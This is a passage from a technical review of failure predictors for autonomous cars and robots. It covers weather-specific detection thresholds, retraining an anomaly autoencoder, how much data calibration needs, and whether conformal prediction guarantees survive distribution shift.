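The shared threshold for DAWN came from all four kinds of weather together, and the one for BDD100K came from clear days. Separate thresholds raised the share of objects found from about 75 to 81 per cent in fog, and from 64–72 to about 80 per cent at night. But the detector then reported 43 to 117 non-existent objects in every night image, and a planner could hardly use such output. The number is so high partly because the detector misses 11 to 18 per cent of objects even at the lowest confidence it records, so a limit of 20 per cent on missed objects leaves little room to discard doubtful boxes.

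Taylor and colleagues also compared the thresholds by a weighted error total, in which each miss counted as a fixed number of false alarms. The total with separate thresholds was between 0.98 and 1.03 times the total with a single one, so separate thresholds gave no real gain. They change the balance between misses and false alarms but don't make the detector better at telling real objects from false ones.

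A failure predictor would face the same limit. In SelfOracle's bad-weather drives, the 1 per cent setting kept the alarm on for less of the safe driving than the 5 per cent setting did, but caught fewer failures. A separate threshold for rain could fall between these two settings, but it could not combine the lower false-alarm rate with the higher recall.

Separate thresholds also work only if the car can identify the weather. Taylor and colleagues tried to do this from camera images, but their estimators could not detect fog. If the car classifies night as a clear day, it again misses 28 to 36 per cent of objects, and the opposite error will probably make it report many objects that aren't there. In weather with no labelled images, such as a first sandstorm, no threshold can be chosen and the 20 per cent limit no longer holds.

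Their alternative works without a weather label. A second model estimates the probability that each box is real, and the detector keeps the box if that probability is at least 1 / (1 + λ), where λ is the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. With λ = 10, the cut-off is 9.1 per cent. They trained this model on 21,831 BDD100K images, and its estimates were too low in DAWN's fog. About 17 per cent of the boxes with estimates near the 9.1 per cent cut-off were real, so the detector would discard some boxes in fog that were worth keeping.

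### Retraining on safe driving

In *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Tonella (2022) retrain SelfOracle's autoencoder on frames from the field. Safe driving is plentiful and an autoencoder needs no labels, but it is difficult to decide which frames are safe enough to train on.

Their framework compares the predictor's score with how well the car is driving. It measures driving quality either by the policy's uncertainty, estimated from 128 runs with random neurons switched off, or by the car's distance from the middle of the road. Driving counts as bad when that distance exceeds 1.5 metres on two of the tracks, or 0.5 metres on the narrower Jungle track.

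| | Car is driving well | Car is driving badly |
|---|---|---|
| Score above threshold | Likely false alarm, used for retraining | Likely correct alarm, set aside |
| Score below threshold | Likely safe | Likely missed hazard, set aside |

During retraining, each frame's weight equals its reconstruction error. A frame with an error of 400 counts four times as much as one with an error of 100, so the autoencoder concentrates on the ordinary scenes it rebuilds worst. The framework then calculates a new threshold and replaces the old predictor. (The paper describes the likely false alarms as additions to the training set, but also states that weighted retraining adds no images, so it is unclear exactly how they enter.)

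The next table shows results for the configuration Stocco and Tonella recommend, whose autoencoder compresses each image into 16 numbers. False alarms are frames from sunny laps that the predictor wrongly flags, and recall is for warnings three seconds before failures in rain.

| Track | False alarms before | After, uncertainty filter | After, road-position filter | Recall before | Recall after, either filter |
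|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | 142 | 1 | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| Jungle | 190 | 30 | 0 | 59% | 84% |
| Mountain | 116 | 2 | 0 | 61% | 90% |
| Average | 149 | 11 | 3 | 73% | 91% |

False alarms fell by 94 or 98 per cent, depending on the filter. Recall also rose, which is harder to explain. Stocco and Tonella report that they kept the old threshold, so recall could rise on the same frames only if the retrained autoencoder reconstructed some rainy frames less accurately than before. Part of the rise may come from a change in the test set, because the recall figures for the Jungle track are consistent with 22 failures before retraining and 25 after.

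Retraining can also make an autoencoder worse at rebuilding scenes it used to rebuild well. An earlier version of the method, which duplicates badly rebuilt frames and drops some of the others, changed the errors of well-rebuilt frames by 38 to 42 units on average. Weighting frames instead changed them by 32 to 34 units.

The frames for retraining came from sunny laps of the tracks the autoencoder had already trained on. The experiment shows that weighting can correct false alarms in familiar scenes that the autoencoder had learned poorly. It doesn't show how many frames a new city would require, or whether recall would drop there.

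### When hazards are learned as normal

This kind of retraining can make a predictor stop raising alarms for real danger. Suppose rain thickens until the car leaves the road, and SelfOracle raises the alarm eight seconds before the failure. For the first five seconds of the alarm, the car is still in the middle of the lane and the policy's uncertainty is low, so the framework would label those frames, about 65 of them, as a false alarm, even though they are the most useful part of the warning.

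The weighting makes the mistake worse because the frames with the heaviest rain have the largest errors and therefore get the largest weights. After retraining, the autoencoder would reconstruct heavy rain well and might not raise an alarm the next time it occurs.

Stocco and Tonella's main safeguard is the driving-quality check, which excludes frames in which the policy is uncertain or the car strays. If the policy repeatedly breaks safety rules, they propose taking the car out of service and retraining offline. They acknowledge that a policy may drive reasonably well through scenes that should count as abnormal. They report that this did not happen in their experiments, but it was very unlikely to, because they retrained only on sunny laps that the policy could drive without failing.

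Across all configurations, the two filters recognised 92 and 91 per cent of false alarms on the sunny laps. The study doesn't measure how often they mistake a correct early warning for a false alarm, which is the more important error for safety. A policy that is confidently wrong, like SimLingo in front of a photograph of a road, might pass the uncertainty check until it crashed.

An engineer could hold each frame back from retraining until the car has driven safely for another minute, and delete it if the car fails or a driver takes over. This would still miss some hazards. If the car gets through heavy rain on nine drives out of ten, the frames from those nine drives would train the predictor to treat heavy rain as normal. Testing every retrained predictor on a stored set of old failures would at least show whether it still predicts them.

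Another option is to learn from what happened next instead of from what looked normal. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, predict a simulated race car's path five steps ahead and raise an alarm if that path comes too close to an obstacle. Once the true path is known, they save the cases with large errors, group similar ones and train an extra predictor on each group. The system keeps the old predictors and, from the full set, uses the one that best matches the current driving. Because the recorded path includes any crash, a frame on the way to a crash can't enter the training data as safe.

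In one test, with 5 of the car's 21 laser distance readings missing, the original predictor caught only 48 per cent of collisions. Combining retraining with an adaptive safety margin gave the highest recall in nearly all tests. Lin and colleagues collected 85 to 200 runs for each new condition and assumed that the predictor had the exact position of every obstacle. The results could be much worse on a real road, where the policy may not detect the obstacle at all.

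### Retraining on failures

A predictor can't learn to recognise a new kind of failure from safe driving data. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) describes an aircraft taxiing example in which yellow lines on one runway caused errors in the network that steered the aircraft. A detector trained on the network's failures predicted these cases poorly because no runway in the training data had yellow lines. A new threshold would not have helped the detector recognise them.

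Jadhav and colleagues provide the best recent measurements of learning from failures after deployment. Their predictor reads a robot policy's internal features. After each attempt, they refit only its last layer, which has 130 weights, based on whether the attempt succeeded or failed. The method pulls the weights towards their original values, so a few early results can't change the predictor much.

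One test of refitting used 434 recorded runs of real robot arms with four policies. Partway through, the task changed or a new version of the policy took over. Averaged over the policies, the AUROC after the switch was 0.536 for the original predictor, 0.656 for the refitted one, and 0.613 for one that started from scratch at the switch.

The gain from refitting took time to appear. In the first ten runs after a switch, the original and refitted predictors both had an AUROC of 0.53. In runs 21 to 30, the AUROC was 0.71 for the refitted predictor and 0.51 for the original. Before the switch, when nothing had changed, refitting lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.56.

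Twenty runs is a small requirement for a robot arm only because robot arms fail often. In the team's simulated tests, between 12 and 81 per cent of attempts failed, depending on the condition. At a failure rate of 40 per cent, 20 attempts contain about eight failures. A car that fails on one drive in a thousand would need about 8,000 drives to record eight failures.

### How much data each repair takes

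An engineer can set a threshold without assuming that the scores follow a gamma curve or any other shape. Suppose the threshold is the highest of 99 independent scores from safe driving. A new safe score is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is 1 in 100. With fewer than 99 samples, no such rule can guarantee a false-alarm rate as low as 1 per cent unless it never raises an alarm. Jadhav and colleagues had only five calibration runs for each real robot task. The lowest rate they could have guaranteed was 1 in 6, so they reported no false-alarm rate for the real robots.

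The samples have to be independent. At eleven frames a second, 99 consecutive frames cover nine seconds of one street, and their scores will be nearly the same. For this reason, Lin and colleagues took one sample from each simulated run. An engineer would need about 99 separate drives, or 99 stretches of road far enough apart to have little in common.

The 1 per cent is also an average over all the sets of 99 samples the engineer might have collected. For any one set, the true rate has a 37 per cent chance of being above 1 per cent and a 14 per cent chance of being above 2 per cent.

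The same argument applies to missed failures. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, show that limiting the share of missed failures to ε requires more than 1/ε − 1 unsafe examples. A 5 per cent limit requires at least 20, and they recommend about 30 to avoid too many false alarms.

Measuring recall takes more failures. If a predictor catches about 80 per cent of failures, the number needed to measure this to within 10 points, with 95 per cent confidence, is

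n = 1.96² · 0.8 · 0.2 / 0.1² ≈ 61

| Aim | Data from the target setting |
|---|---|
| Set a threshold for 1% false alarms on average | 99 independent safe samples |
| Be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 1% | 299 independent safe samples, none above the threshold |
| Set a threshold for 5% missed failures on average | About 30 failures |
| Measure a recall near 80% to within 10 points | About 60 failures |
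| Measure a recall near 80% to within 5 points | About 250 failures |

Setting a separate threshold for each condition multiplies these numbers. Four kinds of weather would take a total of 396 safe samples to set the thresholds and a total of about 240 failures to measure recall separately for each kind.

If a car in a new city fails once every 10,000 kilometres, an engineer could collect 99 safe drives in a few weeks, but recording 60 failures would take about 600,000 kilometres of driving. Each failure could also be a crash, and if a safety driver intervenes in time, nobody learns whether the car would have failed.

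Luo and colleagues argue that collecting new data after a shift is not prohibitively expensive, because most of their experiments used only about 50 unsafe examples. But in their driving tests, "unsafe" meant that another road user came within a chosen distance. Such moments are far more common than crashes and cost nothing to record. A predictor tuned on them would warn of other road users coming too close, but it may not help with a wall across the road or a missed red light.

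Where failures are rare and dangerous, an engineer can therefore control how often the alarm interrupts safe driving long before learning how many failures it catches. Until enough failures accumulate, the engineer has to estimate recall from near misses, simulators or other cities, and the driving policy may fail for different reasons in each of these.

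## Can a guarantee on the alarms survive a change of setting?

A statistical guarantee on a predictor's alarms can survive a change of setting if the change is small and the engineer can put a limit on its size in advance. The method widens the safety margin to cover the change. It stops working once the change is as large as the error rate the engineer will accept, and for a car that rarely fails, even a tiny change is enough to reach that rate. Researchers have tested the method in simulations of an aircraft, a robot arm and a swarm of drones, but the main experiments did not include a car.

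### Turning a driving rule into a number

To guarantee anything about a rule, an engineer first needs a numerical measure of how well a drive follows it. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) uses rules written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities change over time. One rule required a simulated car to stay within 2.25 (presumably metres) of the centre of its lane after the first ten seconds.

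At each moment, the car's margin is 2.25 − |c|, where c is the car's distance from the centre. The rule must hold throughout the drive, so the value for the whole drive is the smallest margin. A drive whose greatest distance from the centre is 1.90 has a value of 0.35 and keeps the rule, while one that reaches 2.40 has a value of −0.15 and breaks it.

Longer rules also reduce to one number. If two conditions must both hold, the number is the smaller of their two values, and if something must happen eventually, it is the largest value over the period. Another of the team's rules applied whenever the car was 1.25 or more from the centre. Within the next five seconds, the car had to start a stretch of five seconds in a row at less than that distance.

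Nobody knows the rule's final value during a drive, so Lindemann and colleagues trained a network to predict the rest of the car's path from the path so far, and calculated the rule's value on the prediction. Researchers call this predictive runtime verification.

### Conformal prediction

The network's predicted value is sometimes too optimistic. Conformal prediction measures how optimistic it tends to be, using calibration runs that the network did not train on. The error on each run is the predicted value minus the actual one, so a prediction of 0.60 and an actual value of 0.35 give an error of 0.25.

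The engineer sorts the n errors from smallest to largest and uses the k-th as a safety margin:

k = (n + 1) · (1 − δ), rounded up

where δ is the share of runs on which the error may exceed the margin. With 200 runs and δ = 0.05, k is 191. Suppose the 191st error is 0.40. The predictor then subtracts 0.40 from every predicted value and raises an alarm if the result is zero or less.

By the same ranking argument as for a threshold set on 99 safe samples, the chance that a new run's error is no larger than the 191st smallest is at least 191/201, just over 95 per cent. This holds however bad the network is, but a worse network needs a larger margin, which causes more false alarms.

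Lindemann and colleagues tested the method in CARLA with two lane-keeping controllers on a long left-hand bend. For each controller they recorded 1,000 drives and used 700 to train the network, 200 for calibration and 100 for testing. With a target of 95 per cent, the margin covered the error on 92 to 98 of the 100 test drives, depending on the controller and the rule. The car broke a rule without an alarm on at most two drives.

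### What the guarantee covers

The 5 per cent is a share of all drives, not of the drives that fail, so it doesn't directly guarantee recall. If the car breaks the rule on a share p of drives, the guarantee implies only that

recall ≥ 1 − δ / p

If δ = 0.05 and the car breaks the rule on 10 per cent of drives, the predictor catches at least half of the violations. If the car breaks it on 5 per cent or fewer, a predictor that never raises an alarm would satisfy the guarantee.

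Calibrating on successful runs limits false alarms. For example, an engineer could reset the alarm threshold using data from safe driving. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) calibrates this way for a two-armed robot, using only the highest score from each normal run.

Lindemann and colleagues made only one prediction per drive, at a fixed point in the bend. A predictor that checks every frame has many more chances to be wrong, so an engineer would need to calibrate it on the worst error in each drive to make the limit cover every moment. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* describes calibrating this way as simple but conservative.

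### Why a new setting breaks the guarantee

The ranking argument works only if the new run comes from the same source as the calibration runs. If errors are larger in the new setting, a new error will probably rank near the top, and the old margin will cover fewer runs than intended. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) points out that this failure is hard to notice because the bounds look as plausible as before.

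Coverage can fall far below its target when the setting changes. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) used 1,000 synthetic images to calibrate a network that estimates a spacecraft's orientation, with the aim that its bounds would contain the true orientation for 90 per cent of images. They did so for only 9 to 13 per cent of one set of real images and 21 to 27 per cent of another. To reach 90 per cent on the worse set, the bounds would have to be five or six times as wide and would include about 78 per cent of all possible orientations.

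Even a mild change of setting can double the error rate. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) tested image classifiers on new pictures that other researchers had collected by closely following the original procedure. Coverage was 88 per cent instead of 95 on one dataset and 80 per cent instead of 90 on another. The limits on missed objects that Taylor and colleagues set for each kind of weather also depend on the assumption that new data come from the same distribution as the calibration data.

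### Allowing for a limited shift

*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to a target setting that differs from the source. The engineer assumes the statistical distance between the two settings is at most ε and chooses a larger margin to cover the worst case within that limit.

They measure distance with an f-divergence, which compares how probable each possible run x is in the target setting, P(x), and in the source setting, P₀(x). For a list of separate possibilities, it is

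D = Σ P₀(x) · f( P(x) / P₀(x) )

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, so identical settings have a distance of zero. Choosing f(z) = ½|z − 1| gives the total variation distance, ½ Σ |P(x) − P₀(x)|, which runs from 0 to 1. If it rains on 10 per cent of drives in the simulator and 15 per cent on the road, and nothing else differs, the distance is ½ · (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.05.

Suppose a margin covers a share β of the errors in the source setting. In the worst case, the share it covers in the target setting is

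g(β) = the smallest z from 0 to 1 for which β · f(z/β) + (1 − β) · f((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ ε

For total variation, the left side simplifies to |z − β|, so g(β) = max(β − ε, 0). To cover a share 1 − δ of target runs, the margin must cover a share 1 − δ + ε of source runs.

The table shows this calculation for 90 per cent confidence (δ = 0.10), without the small correction for the limited number of calibration runs. The last column gives the margin if errors follow a bell curve centred on zero.

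| Permitted distance ε | Quantile of the source errors | Fewest calibration runs | Margin, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9 | 1.28 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 19 | 1.64 |
| 0.09 | 99% | 99 | 2.33 |
| 0.10 or more | None | No number is enough | No finite margin |

At a distance of 0.10, the engineer would need the 100 per cent quantile, the largest error that could occur. No number of calibration runs can reveal it. Zhao and colleagues state the general condition that, with total variation as the distance, there is no finite bound once ε is at least δ.

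This cut-off depends on which distance is used. With the chi-squared distance, f(z) = (z − 1)², a finite margin exists for any finite limit, given enough calibration runs. But that distance is infinite if the target setting contains anything that could never occur in the source setting, such as a wall painted with a picture of a road. Total variation can allow for such events if they are rare.

### Experiments in simulation

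Zhao and colleagues tested the method in simulation, on an F-16 aircraft and a robot arm. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extended it to groups of vehicles and tested it on simulated drones flying between obstacles. The target coverage was 80 per cent in every case below. The last column is calculated from the estimated distance, again without the small correction.

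| System | Change from source to target | Calibration runs | Estimated distance | Quantile used instead of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | Standard deviation of the noise in its height rises from 3 to 3.5 feet | 2,000 | 0.142 | 94.2% |
| Robot arm | Area where the box starts moves by 1 cm in two directions | 1,500 | 0.051 | 85.1% |
| One drone in a group of 5 | Intended speed falls from 6 to 5.9 | 500 | 0.172 | 97.2% |
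| Group of 5 drones | Same | 500 | 0.140 | 94.0% |
| Group of 7 drones | Same | 500 | 0.077 | 87.7% |
| Group of 10 drones | Same | 500 | 0.145 | 94.5% |

The teams repeated each experiment 50 times. For the F-16, only the corrected method reached 80 per cent coverage. For the single drone, the corrected method's results centred above 80 per cent. For the group of five, the uncorrected method fell short of the target.

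The correction makes the alarms more cautious, but the papers focus on coverage and don't count the extra false alarms. If prediction errors followed a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.3, the 80 per cent quantile would be 0.25 and the 97.2 per cent quantile would be 0.57. Under the lane-keeping rule, the uncorrected predictor would then raise an alarm when the car's predicted distance from the limit was 0.25 or less, and the corrected predictor would raise one at 0.57 or less.

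Both papers also offer a version that gives a separate bound for each part of a rule, so an engineer can see which part the system is likely to break. This version is even more cautious. In one drone test with a target of 70 per cent, it covered all 100 test runs with each of three prediction networks, while the simpler version covered 78, 69 and 87.

Small changes in these experiments produced large distances. Slowing the drones by less than 2 per cent produced a distance of 0.172 for the single drone, most of the 0.20 that an 80 per cent target allows. With a 90 per cent target, four of the six cases in the table would have had no finite bound.

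### When failures are rare

Guaranteeing any recall requires δ to be smaller than the car's failure rate, and the bound is finite only if ε, the permitted distance, is smaller than δ. The permitted distance must therefore be smaller than the failure rate.

Suppose a car breaks a rule on one drive in a thousand and an engineer wants to guarantee 80 per cent recall. Then δ must be 0.0002, which requires at least 4,999 calibration drives even with no shift. If there is a shift, the distance must be below 0.0002. Moving the robot arm's box by a centimetre produced a distance about 250 times that limit.

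The predictor may still catch most failures in practice, because the guarantee describes the worst case that the assumed distance allows. But for rare failures, the total variation method can't establish this in advance.

### Knowing the size of the shift

The method requires a limit on the distance before anyone uses the predictor in the new setting, but measuring the distance takes data from that setting. Zhao and colleagues estimated it for the robot arm by comparing prediction errors on 800 source runs and 800 target runs. An engineer with 800 target runs could calibrate on them and wouldn't need the correction.

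They reply that they estimated the distance only to validate the method. In practice, they treat ε as a tuning parameter, as engineers do in robust control when they design a controller to tolerate a chosen amount of error in its model. Zhao and colleagues repeat this answer in the 2025 paper and acknowledge that ε is often not known exactly beforehand.

This is a reasonable way to add caution, but the guarantee then depends on a guess about the distance. If the guess is slightly too low, the harm is limited. For example, if an engineer aims for 90 per cent coverage and allows for a distance of 0.05, but the true distance is 0.12, coverage is still at least 83 per cent.

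The distance between the prediction errors in two settings is hard to guess because it can be much smaller than the distance between the settings as a whole. In the F-16 example, the noise is independent at each of 106 time steps, so the distance between whole flights is roughly 0.7. The method was usable only because the distance between the errors was 0.142, and measuring those errors requires flying in the target setting.

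The gap between a simulator and a physical car may be too large for the method. Stocco and colleagues found that it had a large effect on one Donkey Car policy's uncertainty, meaning a shift of at least 0.8 standard deviations. If scores followed normal distributions of equal width, a shift of 0.8 would give a total variation distance of about 0.31, and the method could not guarantee even 70 per cent coverage. Prediction errors might shift less than uncertainty did, but the study did not measure them.

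Cauchois and colleagues suggest estimating a plausible shift from the source data alone. Their method searches for large groups of similar examples on which the usual margin covers too few errors, then widens the margin until it covers enough of them. On the new image datasets, this gave better coverage than the standard method without making the sets of possible labels much larger. For a car, it could account for a city with more night driving or more sharp bends than the source city. It has less information about hazards that the source data doesn't contain. Cauchois and colleagues also say that the right amount of robustness is still an open question.

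A small number of drives in the new setting can at least test the guess. These drives must be completed but need not include failures, because every completed drive has a predicted and an actual value. If the margin covers the error on all of 29 independent drives, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that it covers the error on at least 90 per cent of drives in that setting. But nine such drives are enough to calibrate a new 90 per cent margin, so the robust method is most useful for the first few drives in a new setting.

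### Estimating the shift while driving

Another approach is to adjust the calibration data to resemble the new setting. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) explains the usual method, which weights each calibration run by how much more common its inputs are in the target setting:

w(x) = P(x) / P₀(x)

If it rains on 10 per cent of calibration drives and 40 per cent of drives in the new city, each wet calibration drive gets a weight of 4 and each dry one a weight of 0.67. The engineer then takes the quantile of the weighted errors. This requires only inputs from the new city, not failures or labels.

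The method assumes that the same inputs lead to the same errors in both places. That would be false if drivers in the new city pulled out more abruptly in scenes that otherwise looked the same. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) shows how to combine the two approaches by estimating the change in inputs from target data and assuming a limit only for the change in outcomes, which can't be estimated from unlabelled data. The assumed limit can then be smaller, but the engineer still has to guess it.

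The weights are also hard to estimate when the input is a camera image with millions of pixels. Cauchois and colleagues think estimating them is probably impossible for high-dimensional data. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, estimate them from a small set of recorded movements in the target setting and apply them to rules in signal temporal logic. This is more realistic because recorded movements contain far fewer numbers than images.

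*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) instead calculates a limit on the gap between a simulator and a real system that holds with a stated probability. The limit covers how the system moves in response to its controls. It would not cover perception errors, which seem to have caused most of the mismatches that Lambertenghi and colleagues found between simulated and physical cars.

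A predictor can also track the shift during driving by comparing each prediction with the car's actual position a few seconds later and checking whether the error stayed within the margin. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) analyses a method that uses departures from the intended coverage to detect drift, including drift that goes back and forth. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) aims to make such methods adapt faster. Both papers develop general statistical methods rather than driving systems.

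Some delay in detecting a shift is unavoidable. Suppose coverage falls from 90 to 70 per cent when a car enters fog, and the predictor reports a shift if at least 7 of 30 independent checks exceed the margin. It would detect the fall about 84 per cent of the time, and would report a shift about 3 per cent of the time when nothing had changed. If the checks have to be ten seconds apart to be roughly independent, the 30 checks take five minutes, and the car may have left the fog or crashed by then.

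Self-checking works well for a lane-keeping rule if the car can measure its own position reliably, but less well for a rule about keeping a safe distance from other road users. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian, both the predicted distance and the distance it later measures leave the pedestrian out, so the check finds no error.
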